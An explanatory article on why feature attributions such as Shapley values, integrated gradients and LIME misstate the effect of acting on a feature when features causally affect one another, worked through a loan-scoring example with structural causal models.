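# Why feature attributions cannot guide action when changing one feature changes others

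## What does a feature attribution measure, and what does acting on it assume?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine-learning model's output. A model takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, such as a credit score, a probability of illness, or a house price. A feature attribution divides that number among the features, giving each a score that shows how much it pushed the number up or down. The scores are relative to a baseline, often the model's average output over a population. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution as one of the main interfaces between complex models and the people who use them.

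Someone a bank has turned down may want to know why, and will probably also want to know what to do about it. A feature attribution helps explain the refusal, but it is less clear whether it helps the person decide what to do. An action tends to change more than one feature, so a person who earns more, for example, will usually save more as well.

### A refused loan

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a case with numbers small enough to follow by hand. An applicant has an annual salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. Write X1 for the salary and X2 for the balance. The bank's model computes the score

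f = X1 + 5·X2 − 225,000

and the bank grants the loan once the score reaches zero. This applicant scores 75,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −25,000, so the bank refuses.

A second equation describes the applicants rather than the bank. People who hope to buy a home put aside 30 per cent of their salary, so that

X2 := 0.3·X1 + U2

where U2 stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as an inheritance or an expensive car. The sign := has a direction. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side: a higher salary raises the balance, while a gift from an aunt raises the balance and does nothing for the salary. For this applicant the salary accounts for 22,500 of the balance, which leaves a U2 of 2,500. The bank's model does not contain this equation at all. It takes the two numbers as they come.

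An attribution also needs a population to compare the applicant with. Suppose the average salary is 90,000 and the average balance is 30,000, so U2 averages 3,000. These averages are an addition to the published example; in their simulation, Karimi and colleagues draw salaries around a mean of 100,000 and let U2 average zero. The average score is then 90,000 + 150,000 − 225,000 = 15,000. The applicant scores 40,000 below that, and the attribution divides this shortfall between salary and balance.

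### Dividing the shortfall

The best-studied rule for the division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the features are the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based their SHAP method and the software of the same name on the Shapley value.

The idea is to start out knowing nothing about the applicant, when the best guess at the score is the population average, and then to reveal the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the distance the guess moves when that feature arrives. Since the distance can depend on what came earlier, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. In symbols, let d be the number of features and v(S) the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature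 i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the features in S. The first is a probability: put all the features in a random order, and it is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i. The values of all the features always add up to the applicant's score minus the average score.

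The formula leaves v(S) open, since someone has to decide what to put in for a feature that is still unknown. The marginal Shapley value fills it in from that feature's overall distribution and ignores the features already revealed. So even after learning that the applicant earns 75,000, it goes on using 30,000 as the expected balance. (The conditional Shapley value would take the low salary as a hint that the balance is probably low too, and the choice between the two is a long-running dispute.)

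With two features there are only two orders to go through:

| Order of inclusion | Nothing known | First feature known | Both known | Credit to salary | Credit to balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, then balance | 15,000 | 0 | −25,000 | −15,000 | −25,000 |
| Balance, then salary | 15,000 | −10,000 | −25,000 | −15,000 | −25,000 |

The score is a plain weighted sum, so the orders agree and averaging them changes nothing. Salary gets −15,000 and balance gets −25,000, which add up to the −40,000.

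Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models as a corollary. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The salary gets 1 × (75,000 − 90,000) = −15,000 and the balance gets 5 × (25,000 − 30,000) = −25,000. Their corollary adds these attributions to the model's constant term, which looks like a slip. The constant here is −225,000, and adding −40,000 to it gives −265,000, far from the applicant's score. The starting point has to be the average score of 15,000, which is also what their general definition gives.

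The shortcut makes it easy to see that an attribution measures how far the applicant is from the baseline, in units of score, rather than how sensitive the score is to a change. An applicant who earned exactly 90,000 would get a salary attribution of zero, but one more dollar of salary would still raise the model's output by one dollar.

The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is someone the bank would accept who has the same 75,000 salary and a balance of 30,000, the attribution assigns the whole shortfall of 25,000 to the balance. If it is instead an acceptable person with a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 25,000, the attribution assigns the whole shortfall to the salary. The applicant and the model are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey show the same thing with a model that multiplies its two inputs, and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

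### From scores to advice

If the applicant saw the two marginal values, −25,000 for the balance and −15,000 for the salary, they would naturally conclude that the balance matters more and that they should work on it.

The arithmetic seems to support this. Raising the balance to the average of 30,000 would recover 25,000 points, exactly what the applicant needs. Raising the salary to the average of 90,000 would apparently recover only 15,000, leaving the applicant 10,000 points short.

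The makers of the software know that people read the scores this way. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn that it is tempting but often misleading to assume that such tools identify what decision makers should manipulate. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations around end users, provides some evidence that lay users make the same assumption. Participants with a personal stake in a prediction about their house or health looked to the explanation for ways to improve the result. They tended to assume without warrant that it described causes, though a few wanted firmer evidence before acting, especially when their own health was at stake.

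In a more recent study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on six features of real credit applications. They interviewed nine people about its output, presented as a decision on raising a credit card limit, and the SHAP scores that explained it. Participants mostly read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information an explanation lacked, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing. Xuan and colleagues give as a typical case a user who correctly identifies the features that contributed most but wrongly infers that a feature with a negative score should be increased. Further explanations, on a dashboard or from a chatbot, did not reliably correct such misreadings. Nine interviews cannot establish how common the mistake is among people who have been refused a loan, but they suggest that careless reading of the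 chart is not the only cause.

For the reading to be right, the applicant has to assume that the other features stay the same when one changes. The 15,000 points for the salary are what the model's output would gain if the salary rose to 90,000 and the balance stayed at 25,000.

Karimi and colleagues identify this assumption in counterfactual explanations, which describe the most similar case that would have got a different decision. (The two acceptable people above, with the 30,000 balance and the 100,000 salary, are the counterfactual explanations in their loan example.) They show that one can turn such a description directly into a list of actions only if nothing else depends on the features the person changes, or if the person actively keeps everything else fixed. The same conditions apply to turning an attribution into a plan. Keeping everything else fixed itself takes action. After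 a raise of 10,000, an applicant who normally saves 30 per cent would have to get rid of 3,000 in new savings to keep the balance at 25,000, which nobody who wants a loan would do.

In the loan example, the assumption fails only for salary. The balance affects nothing except the score, so the 25,000 points for the balance are a fair estimate of what topping it up would achieve. Because the salary figure is unreliable, so is the comparison between the two, which was the whole basis of the advice.

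Acting on a feature is also harder than the example suggests. People change their balance by working overtime, selling a car or borrowing from relatives, and each of these actions changes a different combination of features. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that to act on any explanation that singles out features, a person needs to know what causes those features to change in the real world, which may not be obvious.

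Software often labels the marginal Shapley value "interventional", which is defensible because the value describes interventions on the program's inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which gave the causal argument for the marginal value, distinguishes these inputs from a person's true features. It says that its argument does not depend on causal relations among the features outside the computer. Typing 90,000 into the salary field of an application form leaves the number in the balance field unchanged, but a real raise to 90,000 changes the balance too. The marginal value therefore correctly describes how the program responds to its inputs, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of a raise.

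### Effects of an action

We can describe what a raise does with a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives a textbook treatment. For the loan applicants, the SCM has two equations. The salary is X1 := U1, which is pure noise in this example, and the balance is X2 := 0.3·X1 + U2. The bank's formula then computes a score from the salary and the balance.

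The causal graph is the diagram of these equations, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. Here it has arrows from salary to balance, from salary to score and from balance to score. One feature is downstream of another if an arrow, or a chain of arrows, leads to it from the other, so balance is downstream of salary but salary is not downstream of balance. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare attribution methods on a graph of the same shape. They point out that the marginal value, which they call "off-manifold", leaves out the upstream feature's influence through the downstream one.

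An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the variable and keeps those that point out. Under do(X2 = 30,000), the balance becomes 30,000 whatever the applicant earns, and the salary remains at 75,000. The intervention do(X1 = 85,000) changes the balance as well as the salary, because the savings equation still applies.

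Taken literally, do(X2 = 30,000) also means that the applicant's salary no longer feeds the account, but a family loan wouldn't stop the applicant from saving. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow an additive intervention, which adds 5,000 to the balance and lets the saving continue. For this action, both interventions give the same result.

A raise of 10,000 would bring the applicant's salary to 85,000. The applicant's U2 stays at 2,500, the value found earlier. To model the raise, we replace the salary equation with the new figure. The savings equation then gives a balance of 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000. The score is now 85,000 + 140,000 − 225,000 = 0, and the bank grants the loan.

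The change in the score has two parts:

- The direct effect is the change in the model output when the salary changes and all other features remain fixed. With the balance still at 25,000, the score rises by 10,000.
- The indirect effect is the change that comes through downstream features. The balance grows by 3,000 and the model multiplies this by five, which adds 15,000.

The total effect, here 25,000, is the change after the intervention has passed through everything downstream. In a linear model, it is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. For an extra 5,000 in the bank, the direct and total effects are both 25,000 because no other feature lies downstream of the balance.

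For simplicity, the savings equation leaves out time, whereas a real balance would need months to catch up with a raise. All three effects are also measured on the model output, not on the outcome, which is the real-world quantity the model is built to predict. Here the outcome is whether the applicant repays the loan, and it need not change when the score does.

### The word "confounding"

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things whose relation someone is studying. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a patient's health, which influences both the treatment a doctor prescribes and how well the patient recovers. If the doctor keeps the expensive treatment for the sickest patients, the treatment will look worse than it is. Dillon and colleagues also define a confounded feature by a common cause. People often use the word more loosely, as when they say that a feature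 such as the balance "confounds" advice about the salary.

The balance is a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path from salary to score, rather than a common cause of the two. In the looser use, "confounding" means only that the effect of the action includes the effect of the change in the downstream feature, so a raise affects the score through the balance as well as through the salary's own contribution.

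In the same graph, salary is strictly a confounder when the question is how the balance affects the score, because salary raises the balance and also raises the score directly. To estimate the balance's effect, one should therefore compare applicants with equal salaries. Comparing applicants with equal balances, however, would understate the effect of a raise. A raise of 10,000 would appear to add only 10,000 points, because the comparison would leave out the 15,000 points that come through the savings account.

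## How far can an attribution differ from the effect of an action?

In the loan example, each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points to the score, 1 directly and 1.5 (5 × 0.3) through savings. The attribution is based on the model's weight for salary, which is 1.

If salary has a weight of 1, an applicant who is 25,000 points short would appear to need a raise of 25,000, to the salary of 100,000 in one of the counterfactual explanations that Karimi and colleagues describe. But a raise of 10,000, to 85,000, is enough because the applicant's balance rises with the salary. An applicant who waited for the larger raise would have a balance of 32,500 and a score of 37,500.

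The marginal Shapley values also rank the two features differently from the effects of raising each to its average. They put the balance first, but raising the salary would add 37,500 points and raising the balance would add 25,000. The salary's effect is larger partly because the balance would grow by 4,500 as a result. Per dollar, the balance still has the larger effect, at 5 points against 2.5. An extra 10,000 in salary would therefore add as many points as an extra 5,000 in savings, and which is easier to get depends on the applicant's circumstances.

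### The general linear case

The same bookkeeping works for any number of features, provided the equations are linear. Collect the d features in a column X and their noise terms in a column U. Write b_ji for the direct effect of feature i on feature j, so that the savings equation has b₂₁ = 0.3, and put these coefficients in a matrix B, with b_ji in row j and column i. The structural equations and the model are then

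X = BX + U

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds the model's weights and b is a constant that drops out whenever one score is subtracted from another.

X appears on both sides of the first equation. Moving BX to the left gives (I − B)X = U, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

X = (I − B)⁻¹U.

The inverse of I − B exists if the graph has no cycles. In that case, we can number the features so that causes come before their effects, which puts every non-zero entry of B below the diagonal. I − B then has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, and any such matrix has an inverse.

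Now suppose someone raises feature i by one unit and nothing else about their circumstances changes. This amounts to adding 1 to Uᵢ. Every feature shifts by the amount in column i of (I − B)⁻¹, and the output shifts by the weighted sum of those amounts. The total effect of feature i on the output, tᵢ, is therefore the i-th entry of

tᵀ = wᵀ(I − B)⁻¹.

(Setting the feature with do(Xᵢ = xᵢ + 1), rather than adding to it, gives the same answer, because without cycles nothing that feature i changes can come back round to it.)

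Call the entry in row j and column i of the inverse T_ji. It is the total effect of feature i on feature j. T_ii is 1, and T_ji is zero unless j is downstream of i, so the i-th entry splits into

tᵢ = wᵢ + Σ w_j·T_ji

with the sum running over all features j downstream of i. The weight wᵢ is the direct effect. In a linear model the marginal Shapley value is wᵢ times the feature's distance from its average, so it contains nothing from the sum, and the sum is the gap between the attribution and the action. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), a paper on attribution with a causal graph, works through the two-feature case and likewise finds that the indirect effect vanishes from the marginal value.

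An attribution can differ from the effect of an action by any amount, in either direction. If feature j has a nonzero weight in the model, a single causal arrow from i to j can give tᵢ, the effect of changing feature i, any value, depending on the arrow's coefficient. Someone who knows every weight in the model but none of the causal equations therefore can't bound the effect of changing a feature that might affect other features.

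In the linear case, tᵢ does not depend on U, so an extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points for every applicant.

### The inverse as a sum over paths

The inverse looks opaque, but it only adds up the routes by which one feature influences another. Multiplying out shows that

(I − B)(I + B + B² + … + B^(d−1)) = I − B^d.

The entry of B² in row j and column i is Σ b_jk·b_ki, summed over k, with one term for each route from i to j through a single intermediate feature k. The entries of B³ are the corresponding sums over routes with two intermediate features, and so on. Without cycles, a route cannot visit a feature twice, so with d features it has at most d − 1 arrows, and B^d is zero. The inverse of I − B is therefore I + B + B² + … + B^(d−1).

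In a linear model, multiplying the coefficients along each directed path from one feature to another and adding up the products gives the total effect of the first on the second. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) gives this as an equivalent definition of the total effect. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, trace the rule to papers that Sewall Wright published in 1918 and 1934, and illustrate it with the equations X2 = 2·X1, X3 = 3·X1 and Y = 5·X1 + X2 + X3. One more unit of X1 raises Y by 5 directly, 2 through X2 and 3 through X3, so the total effect is 10, twice X1's weight in the equation for Y.

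The paths can also pull against one another. Take three features with b₂₁ = 0.5, b₃₁ = 0.2 and b₃₂ = 0.4, and a model with weights w = (1, 2, −3). Feature 1 reaches the output by four routes:

| Route from feature 1 to the output | Product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1.0 |
| Through feature 2 | 0.5 × 2 | 1.0 |
| Through feature 3 | 0.2 × (−3) | −0.6 |
| Through feature 2, then feature 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 × (−3) | −0.6 |
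| Total effect | | 0.8 |

Listing every path is impractical in a large graph, where the number of paths can grow exponentially. Working backwards is quicker. Feature 3 has nothing downstream, so its total effect is its weight, −3. Feature 2 has a weight of 2 and feeds feature 3, so its total effect is 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.8. Feature 1 feeds both of the others, so its total effect is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.8. Each step reuses the totals already calculated, so the calculation uses each arrow only once.

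Changing feature 1 has the same total effect as changing feature 2, even though feature 2 has twice the weight. The weight equals the total effect only for feature 3.

The weight is the correct causal effect of changing feature 1 while holding every other feature the model uses in place. When someone holds a feature in place, the paths through it drop out of the path rule's sum, as *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) sets out for linear models. Holding feature 2 in place leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and holding both features 2 and 3 in place leaves 1, which is the weight. The error need not shrink as more features are held in place, since 0.4 is further from the weight than 0.8, the effect when neither feature is held.

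### From an effect to a target

People who want a loan usually care more about how many dollars they need than about the effect of each dollar. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) gives a procedure for calculating the amount needed. The procedure adds the prediction to the causal graph as an extra variable, with an arrow from each feature the model uses and the model's weights as the coefficients. It then goes through the features in causal order and calculates two numbers for each: α, how much the feature changes per unit of the action, and μ, the part of its value that the action doesn't affect.

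For a change of salary, the salary itself has α = 1 and μ = 0. The balance has α = 0.3 and μ = 2,500, the applicant's U2. The salary that brings the score to a target s is

c = (s − w·μ − b) / (w·α) = (0 − 12,500 + 225,000) / 2.5 = 85,000.

The naive calculation leaves the balance at 25,000 and gives (0 − 125,000 + 225,000) / 1 = 100,000.

Blöbaum and Shimizu compared the two calculations on 1,000 random linear graphs, each with 70 variables. In each graph they picked one variable as the target, split it at its median into two classes, and trained a logistic regression to predict the class. They then set the feature with the greatest causal effect on the prediction to the recommended value and drew new cases from the altered system. With the naive value, only about 68 per cent of the new cases fell in the intended class, no matter how confident a prediction they aimed for. About half would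 have fallen in that class without any action. With the corrected value, the share kept rising as they aimed for more confident predictions. The 68 per cent figure does not apply to lending or medicine, because random graphs are not a sample of real problems. Blöbaum and Shimizu also assume that the user already knows the causal structure.

They also tried real data on the fuel consumption of 392 cars, using a causal structure estimated from the data. To reach a given number of miles per gallon, the naive calculation recommended either a negative number of cylinders or far too many. The corrected one recommended eight cylinders for 15 miles per gallon, six for 21 and four for 30. No one tested these recommendations on real engines, so the results show that they are plausible but not that they are accurate. The method is now available in LiNGAM, a causal-inference package. Its documentation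 page *Causal Effect on predicted variables* includes an example in which the recommended value for a prediction of 15 is 7.871 cylinders.

### Four kinds of error

The harm the gap does depends on its sign and its size relative to the weight. Two features are enough to produce all the important cases. The loan row keeps its own savings equation, and the other three rows use X2 := 0.5·X1 + U2.

| Error | Model | Direct effect of X1 | Indirect effect | Total effect |
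|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect understated | X1 + 5·X2 − 225,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Lever missed | 4·X2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect cancelled | X1 − 2·X2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sign reversed | X1 − 3·X2 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Even an understated effect can do harm. An applicant who follows the advice does get the loan, but later than necessary. And because a raise of 25,000 is a third of this applicant's salary, someone who believes they need that much may well give up when 10,000 would have been enough.

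When the model does not use X1, the attribution for X1 is zero for every applicant, even though X1 changes the output through X2. Many attribution methods give this result because they satisfy the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not use. The axiom makes sense for an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's program reads the salary field. But for someone looking for a way to change the result, it guarantees a score of zero for any feature that affects the output only through other features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a causal method that gives up the axiom for this reason, so a feature the model does not use can still receive credit if it affects one that the model does use.

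Attributions probably often miss features that a person could usefully change, because model builders like to drop redundant inputs. If the balance already provides most of the predictive information in the salary, an automatic selection procedure may discard the salary. Blöbaum and Shimizu warn that feature selection can remove factors with a significant causal influence in this way. The applicant's chart then omits the salary entirely, rather than giving it a small score.

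In an example from Karimi and colleagues, an agricultural team wants a higher rice yield and can mainly choose where to put the paddy. A model predicts yield from altitude, temperature and other conditions. On average, each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1 °C. A recommendation to move uphill may therefore leave the prediction unchanged, because the drop in temperature can cancel the effect of the higher altitude.

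Karimi and colleagues give no formula for the yield, but suppose the model adds 50 kilograms per hectare for every 100 metres of altitude and another 50 for every degree of warmth. At a fixed temperature, moving the paddy up 100 metres raises the predicted yield by 50 kilograms per hectare. On a real hillside where the move also lowers the temperature by one degree, the prediction gains 50 kilograms for the altitude and loses 50 for the cold, so it doesn't change. A climate-controlled greenhouse, which they mention as an option, would stop altitude from affecting temperature, and the move would then raise the predicted yield by the full 50 kilograms, though the actual yield might differ.

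A feature's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they can nearly cancel without one, which is almost as bad in practice. Suppose the model is X1 − 1.9·X2, and raising X1 by 1 raises X2 by 0.5. The total effect of X1 is then 0.05, so a person would have to change X1 by twenty times as much as its weight suggests to get the same change in the output.

If the indirect effect is negative and larger than the direct effect, the action lowers the score. Take the model X1 − 3·X2 and a person whose X1 is 10 below average. Raising X1 to the average adds 10 points directly, but it also raises X2 by 5, which subtracts 15, so the score falls by 5. Raising X1 further lowers the score further. Yet the marginal Shapley value for X1 is −10, which seems to imply that raising X1 to the average would add 10 points.

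Blöbaum and Shimizu describe a hypothetical medical case in which an attribution and the effect of acting on it could have opposite signs. A classifier labels patients as healthy or sick from the dose of a medicine, blood pressure and heart rate, and gives the dose a large coefficient. A higher dose may also raise blood pressure and heart rate, and so harm the patient further, even though the coefficient might suggest that changing the dose will get the patient classified as healthy. A reversed sign is worse than the other errors when the features describe a body, because a doctor who trusts the explanation and sees the patient deteriorate has a reason to increase the dose again.

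### Smooth nonlinear models

Few models in current use are linear, and people's savings do not follow a straight line either. For smooth functions the chain rule takes the place of the path coefficients. Let each feature follow an equation X_j := g_j(direct causes of X_j) + U_j, where g_j can be any smooth function. The rate at which the output changes with feature i is then

df/dxᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ (∂f/∂x_j)·(dx_j/dxᵢ)

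where the sum again runs over the features downstream of i. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate of change with every other feature fixed, so it does the job that wᵢ did before. The term dx_j/dxᵢ is still a sum over paths, but each path now multiplies slopes instead of constants. The matrix formula survives too, with the gradient of f in place of w and the slopes of the functions g_j in place of B, all taken at the person's current position. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, and the two versions coincide. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) in fact describes the linear effects in this language: the total effect is a derivative, the direct effect is a partial derivative, and the indirect effect is the difference.

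Since the slopes now vary, a feature no longer has a single effect. Suppose that people save a larger share of their income the more they earn, so that X2 := X1²/250,000 + U2. Someone who earns 75,000 still saves 30 per cent, and the applicant's balance and U2 are unchanged. But each extra dollar of salary now adds 60 cents to the balance instead of 30, because the raise also increases the savings rate. The total effect is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4 points per dollar at this salary and 2.6 at a salary of 40,000.

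The size of the step also matters. At 4 points per dollar, a raise of 10,000 would add 40,000 points, but it actually adds 42,000 because the slope gets steeper along the way. The error is small here, but in other cases it can make the advice wrong. With f = X1 − X2 and X2 := X1², the direct effect of X1 is always 1, and the total effect at X1 = 0 is also +1 per unit. From there, a step of 0.5 gains 0.25 points, a step of 1 gains nothing, and a step of 2 loses 2 points. A person who starts at X1 = 1 loses points with any step up.

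So for an action of any size, it is safer to calculate the new position than to multiply a slope by a step. Karimi and colleagues give the formula for equations with additive noise. Go through the downstream features in causal order and compute

new x_j = old x_j + g_j(new causes) − g_j(old causes).

The person's noise term is the same before and after, so it cancels and needs no separate estimate. The calculation ends by putting the new features into the model. It also works for decision trees and other models whose output moves in jumps, where a derivative is zero almost everywhere and so is no use to the applicant. But it requires the functions over the whole range of the step, not just their slopes at one point.

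In a nonlinear model, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Singal and Michailidis show this with X2 = X1 and Y = X1·X2. Moving X1 from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is the change in Y when X1 moves to 1 but X2 stays at 0, and the indirect effect is the change when X1 stays at 0 but X2 moves to 1, as it would have if X1 had changed. Both are zero, because Y rises here only if both features change. When X1 moves from 1 to 2, the direct and indirect effects are 1 each and the total is 3. The total effect is still well defined, so this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what an action will do, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to divide the total among paths or features.

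### LIME, gradients and integrated gradients

Most other popular attribution methods have the same gap as the marginal Shapley value. This is easy to check in a linear model, where each method's score depends only on the weights and some measure of the feature's position.

The simplest method is to report the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output. In a linear model, the gradient is w. Sarpong and Commey say that all gradient-based methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state. That wording is a little too strong for a known model like the bank's, because the gradient correctly describes how the program responds to a change in one input field.

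Integrated gradients is a refinement for models with curves. It starts at a baseline case x′, moves in a straight line to the actual case x, and adds up the partial derivative along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α here is the fraction of the way travelled. For a linear model the derivative is wᵢ throughout, and the result is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With the average applicant as the baseline, this is the same as the marginal Shapley value.

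Integrated gradients credits each feature only with its own direct effect, even though salary and balance change together along the straight line. Michiels and colleagues explain that this happens because each feature's position on the line depends only on α, not on the other features. The applicant's balance is 5,000 below average, and the low salary is responsible for 4,500 of that, but integrated gradients attributes the effect of the whole shortfall to the balance.

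LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does not compute derivatives. It generates artificial cases, scores them with the model, gives more weight to those near the case being explained, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a modified version of LIME, the coefficients are proportional to the original model's gradient if that model is linear. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they extended the result to the default software for tables of numbers, and also proved that a feature the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. They consider both properties desirable, and both are desirable for describing the model. But they also imply that, for the model 4·X2, LIME gives a coefficient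 of zero, apart from sampling noise, to a feature that affects the output only by changing X2, even though acting on that feature would change the output.

The dependence between features disappears when LIME generates its cases. By default, LIME divides the range of each feature into four bins and picks a bin for each feature at random, independently of the others. It therefore runs the bank's model on people with tiny salaries and huge balances as often as on people whose savings match their pay. LIME then fits the simple model to these cases, which contain no trace of the savings equation.

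To measure how this affects rankings, Michiels and colleagues simulated data from a known causal model, fitted a linear predictor, and compared each method's ordering of the features with the ordering by actual causal effect. For features that have no causes among the others, the ordering from integrated gradients differed considerably from the true one. The remaining explanation is the effects through downstream features, since a linear predictor has no curvature that could account for the difference.

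They found a similar pattern in real blood cells. They trained a neural network to recognise cells that had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein of the immune system, and asked which genes drove its predictions. Some genes regulate others by coding for proteins called transcription factors. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave genes at the top of an estimated regulatory network lower ranks than genes one to three steps downstream. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody knows the true network in these cells, and Michiels and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own. The direction is consistent with the linear formula when a model gets most of its information from the regulated genes. A biologist who used such a ranking to decide which gene to switch off would tend to start too far downstream.

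## Can the effect of an action be read from the data without a causal graph?

The methods described so far do not account for the tendency of salary and balance to rise together, which a bank could see in its own records. Other attributions use those records to assign a low salary part of the effect of the low balance that usually goes with it. Researchers have argued for years about whether these attributions are an improvement. They still do not give the effect of an action, because the records show that the two features go together but not why.

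### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The argument is about v(S), the expected score when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version,

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

which is the average score among people who share the known values x_S. To make this easier to compute, they assumed that the features are independent of one another, which gives the marginal version:

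v(S) ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The method's definition and its usual calculation have therefore differed from the start. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent.

Features are rarely independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They wanted to keep the original definition, which uses the conditional expectation, and estimate it better. In its defence, they noted that the conditional expectation predicts the score from the known features with the smallest average squared error.

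In the loan example, people who earn 75,000 have an average balance of 0.3 × 75,000 + 3,000 = 25,500. Someone who knows only that the applicant earns 75,000 should therefore guess a score of 75,000 + 127,500 − 225,000 = −22,500, which is closer to the true score of −25,000 than the marginal guess of 0.

The better guess takes a lot of computation. With d features there are 2^d sets S, more than a million for 20 features, and each needs its own conditional distribution. One option is to treat the features as jointly Gaussian, which gives a formula for all of them. Another is to average over recorded cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the person on the known features. *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) says people usually choose the marginal version for computational reasons, except with tree-based models. *shapr* (2025), which describes a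 software package that grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, likewise says marginal values are still used because they are simple to compute and the software is convenient.

### Conditional values for the loan

Conditional values depend on how much the features vary, so the example also needs standard deviations. Let salary and U2 be Gaussian, with standard deviations of 20,000 and 8,000. These figures, like the averages, are not in the published example. The variance of the balance is (0.3 × 20,000)² + 8,000² = 10,000², and its correlation with salary is 0.6.

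We also need the expected salary of someone whose balance we know. For Gaussian features, this is a linear function of the balance, and its slope is the covariance of salary and balance divided by the variance of the balance. Here the slope is 120,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 1.2. The applicant's balance is 5,000 below average, so the expected salary is 6,000 below average, at 84,000. If we know only the balance, the expected score is 84,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −16,000.

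| Order of inclusion | Nothing known | First feature known | Both known | Credit to salary | Credit to balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, then balance | 15,000 | −22,500 | −25,000 | −37,500 | −2,500 |
| Balance, then salary | 15,000 | −16,000 | −25,000 | −9,000 | −31,000 |
| Conditional Shapley value | | | | −23,250 | −16,750 |

The marginal values were −15,000 for salary and −25,000 for the balance, so the ranking has reversed and salary now comes first. If the savings equation is right, this order is correct for someone who plans to raise one of the two to the average, because raising salary adds 37,500 points and raising the balance adds 25,000.

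However, not all the sizes are right. In the first row, salary receives −37,500, which exactly matches the effect of the raise. In the second row, the balance receives −31,000, but only −25,000 of this is its own contribution. The other −6,000 arises because people with small balances tend to have small salaries. The calculation treats this association as an effect of the balance on salary, as if a gift of 5,000 from an aunt would bring a raise of 6,000.

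A formula separates the two parts. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the distances of salary and balance from their averages. For this applicant and any linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, the conditional values are

φ₁ = w₁δ₁ + ½(0.3·w₂δ₁ − 1.2·w₁δ₂)

φ₂ = w₂δ₂ − ½(0.3·w₂δ₁ − 1.2·w₁δ₂).

The first term in each line is the marginal value, and the rest is a transfer between the features. The transfer term 0.3·w₂δ₁ is the salary's effect through savings, which is real if the savings equation holds. The term 1.2·w₁δ₂ uses the same correlation to infer salary from savings. Because a correlation has no direction, the formula treats the two terms alike and halves both.

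### Setting the inputs of a program

Janzing and colleagues thought that the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee had arrived at through an approximation, was the right quantity, and that Aas and colleagues were improving estimates of the wrong one.

Their main example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, each feature is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and x₂ always equals x₁. With neither feature known, the expected output is ½. In the conditional version, knowing either feature determines the output, because the two are always equal. So x₂ contributes x₁ − ½ when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, and its conditional Shapley value is the average, x₁/2 − ¼. When both features are 1, x₂ has a value of ¼, the same as x₁, even though the model ignores it. The marginal Shapley value of x₂ is zero.

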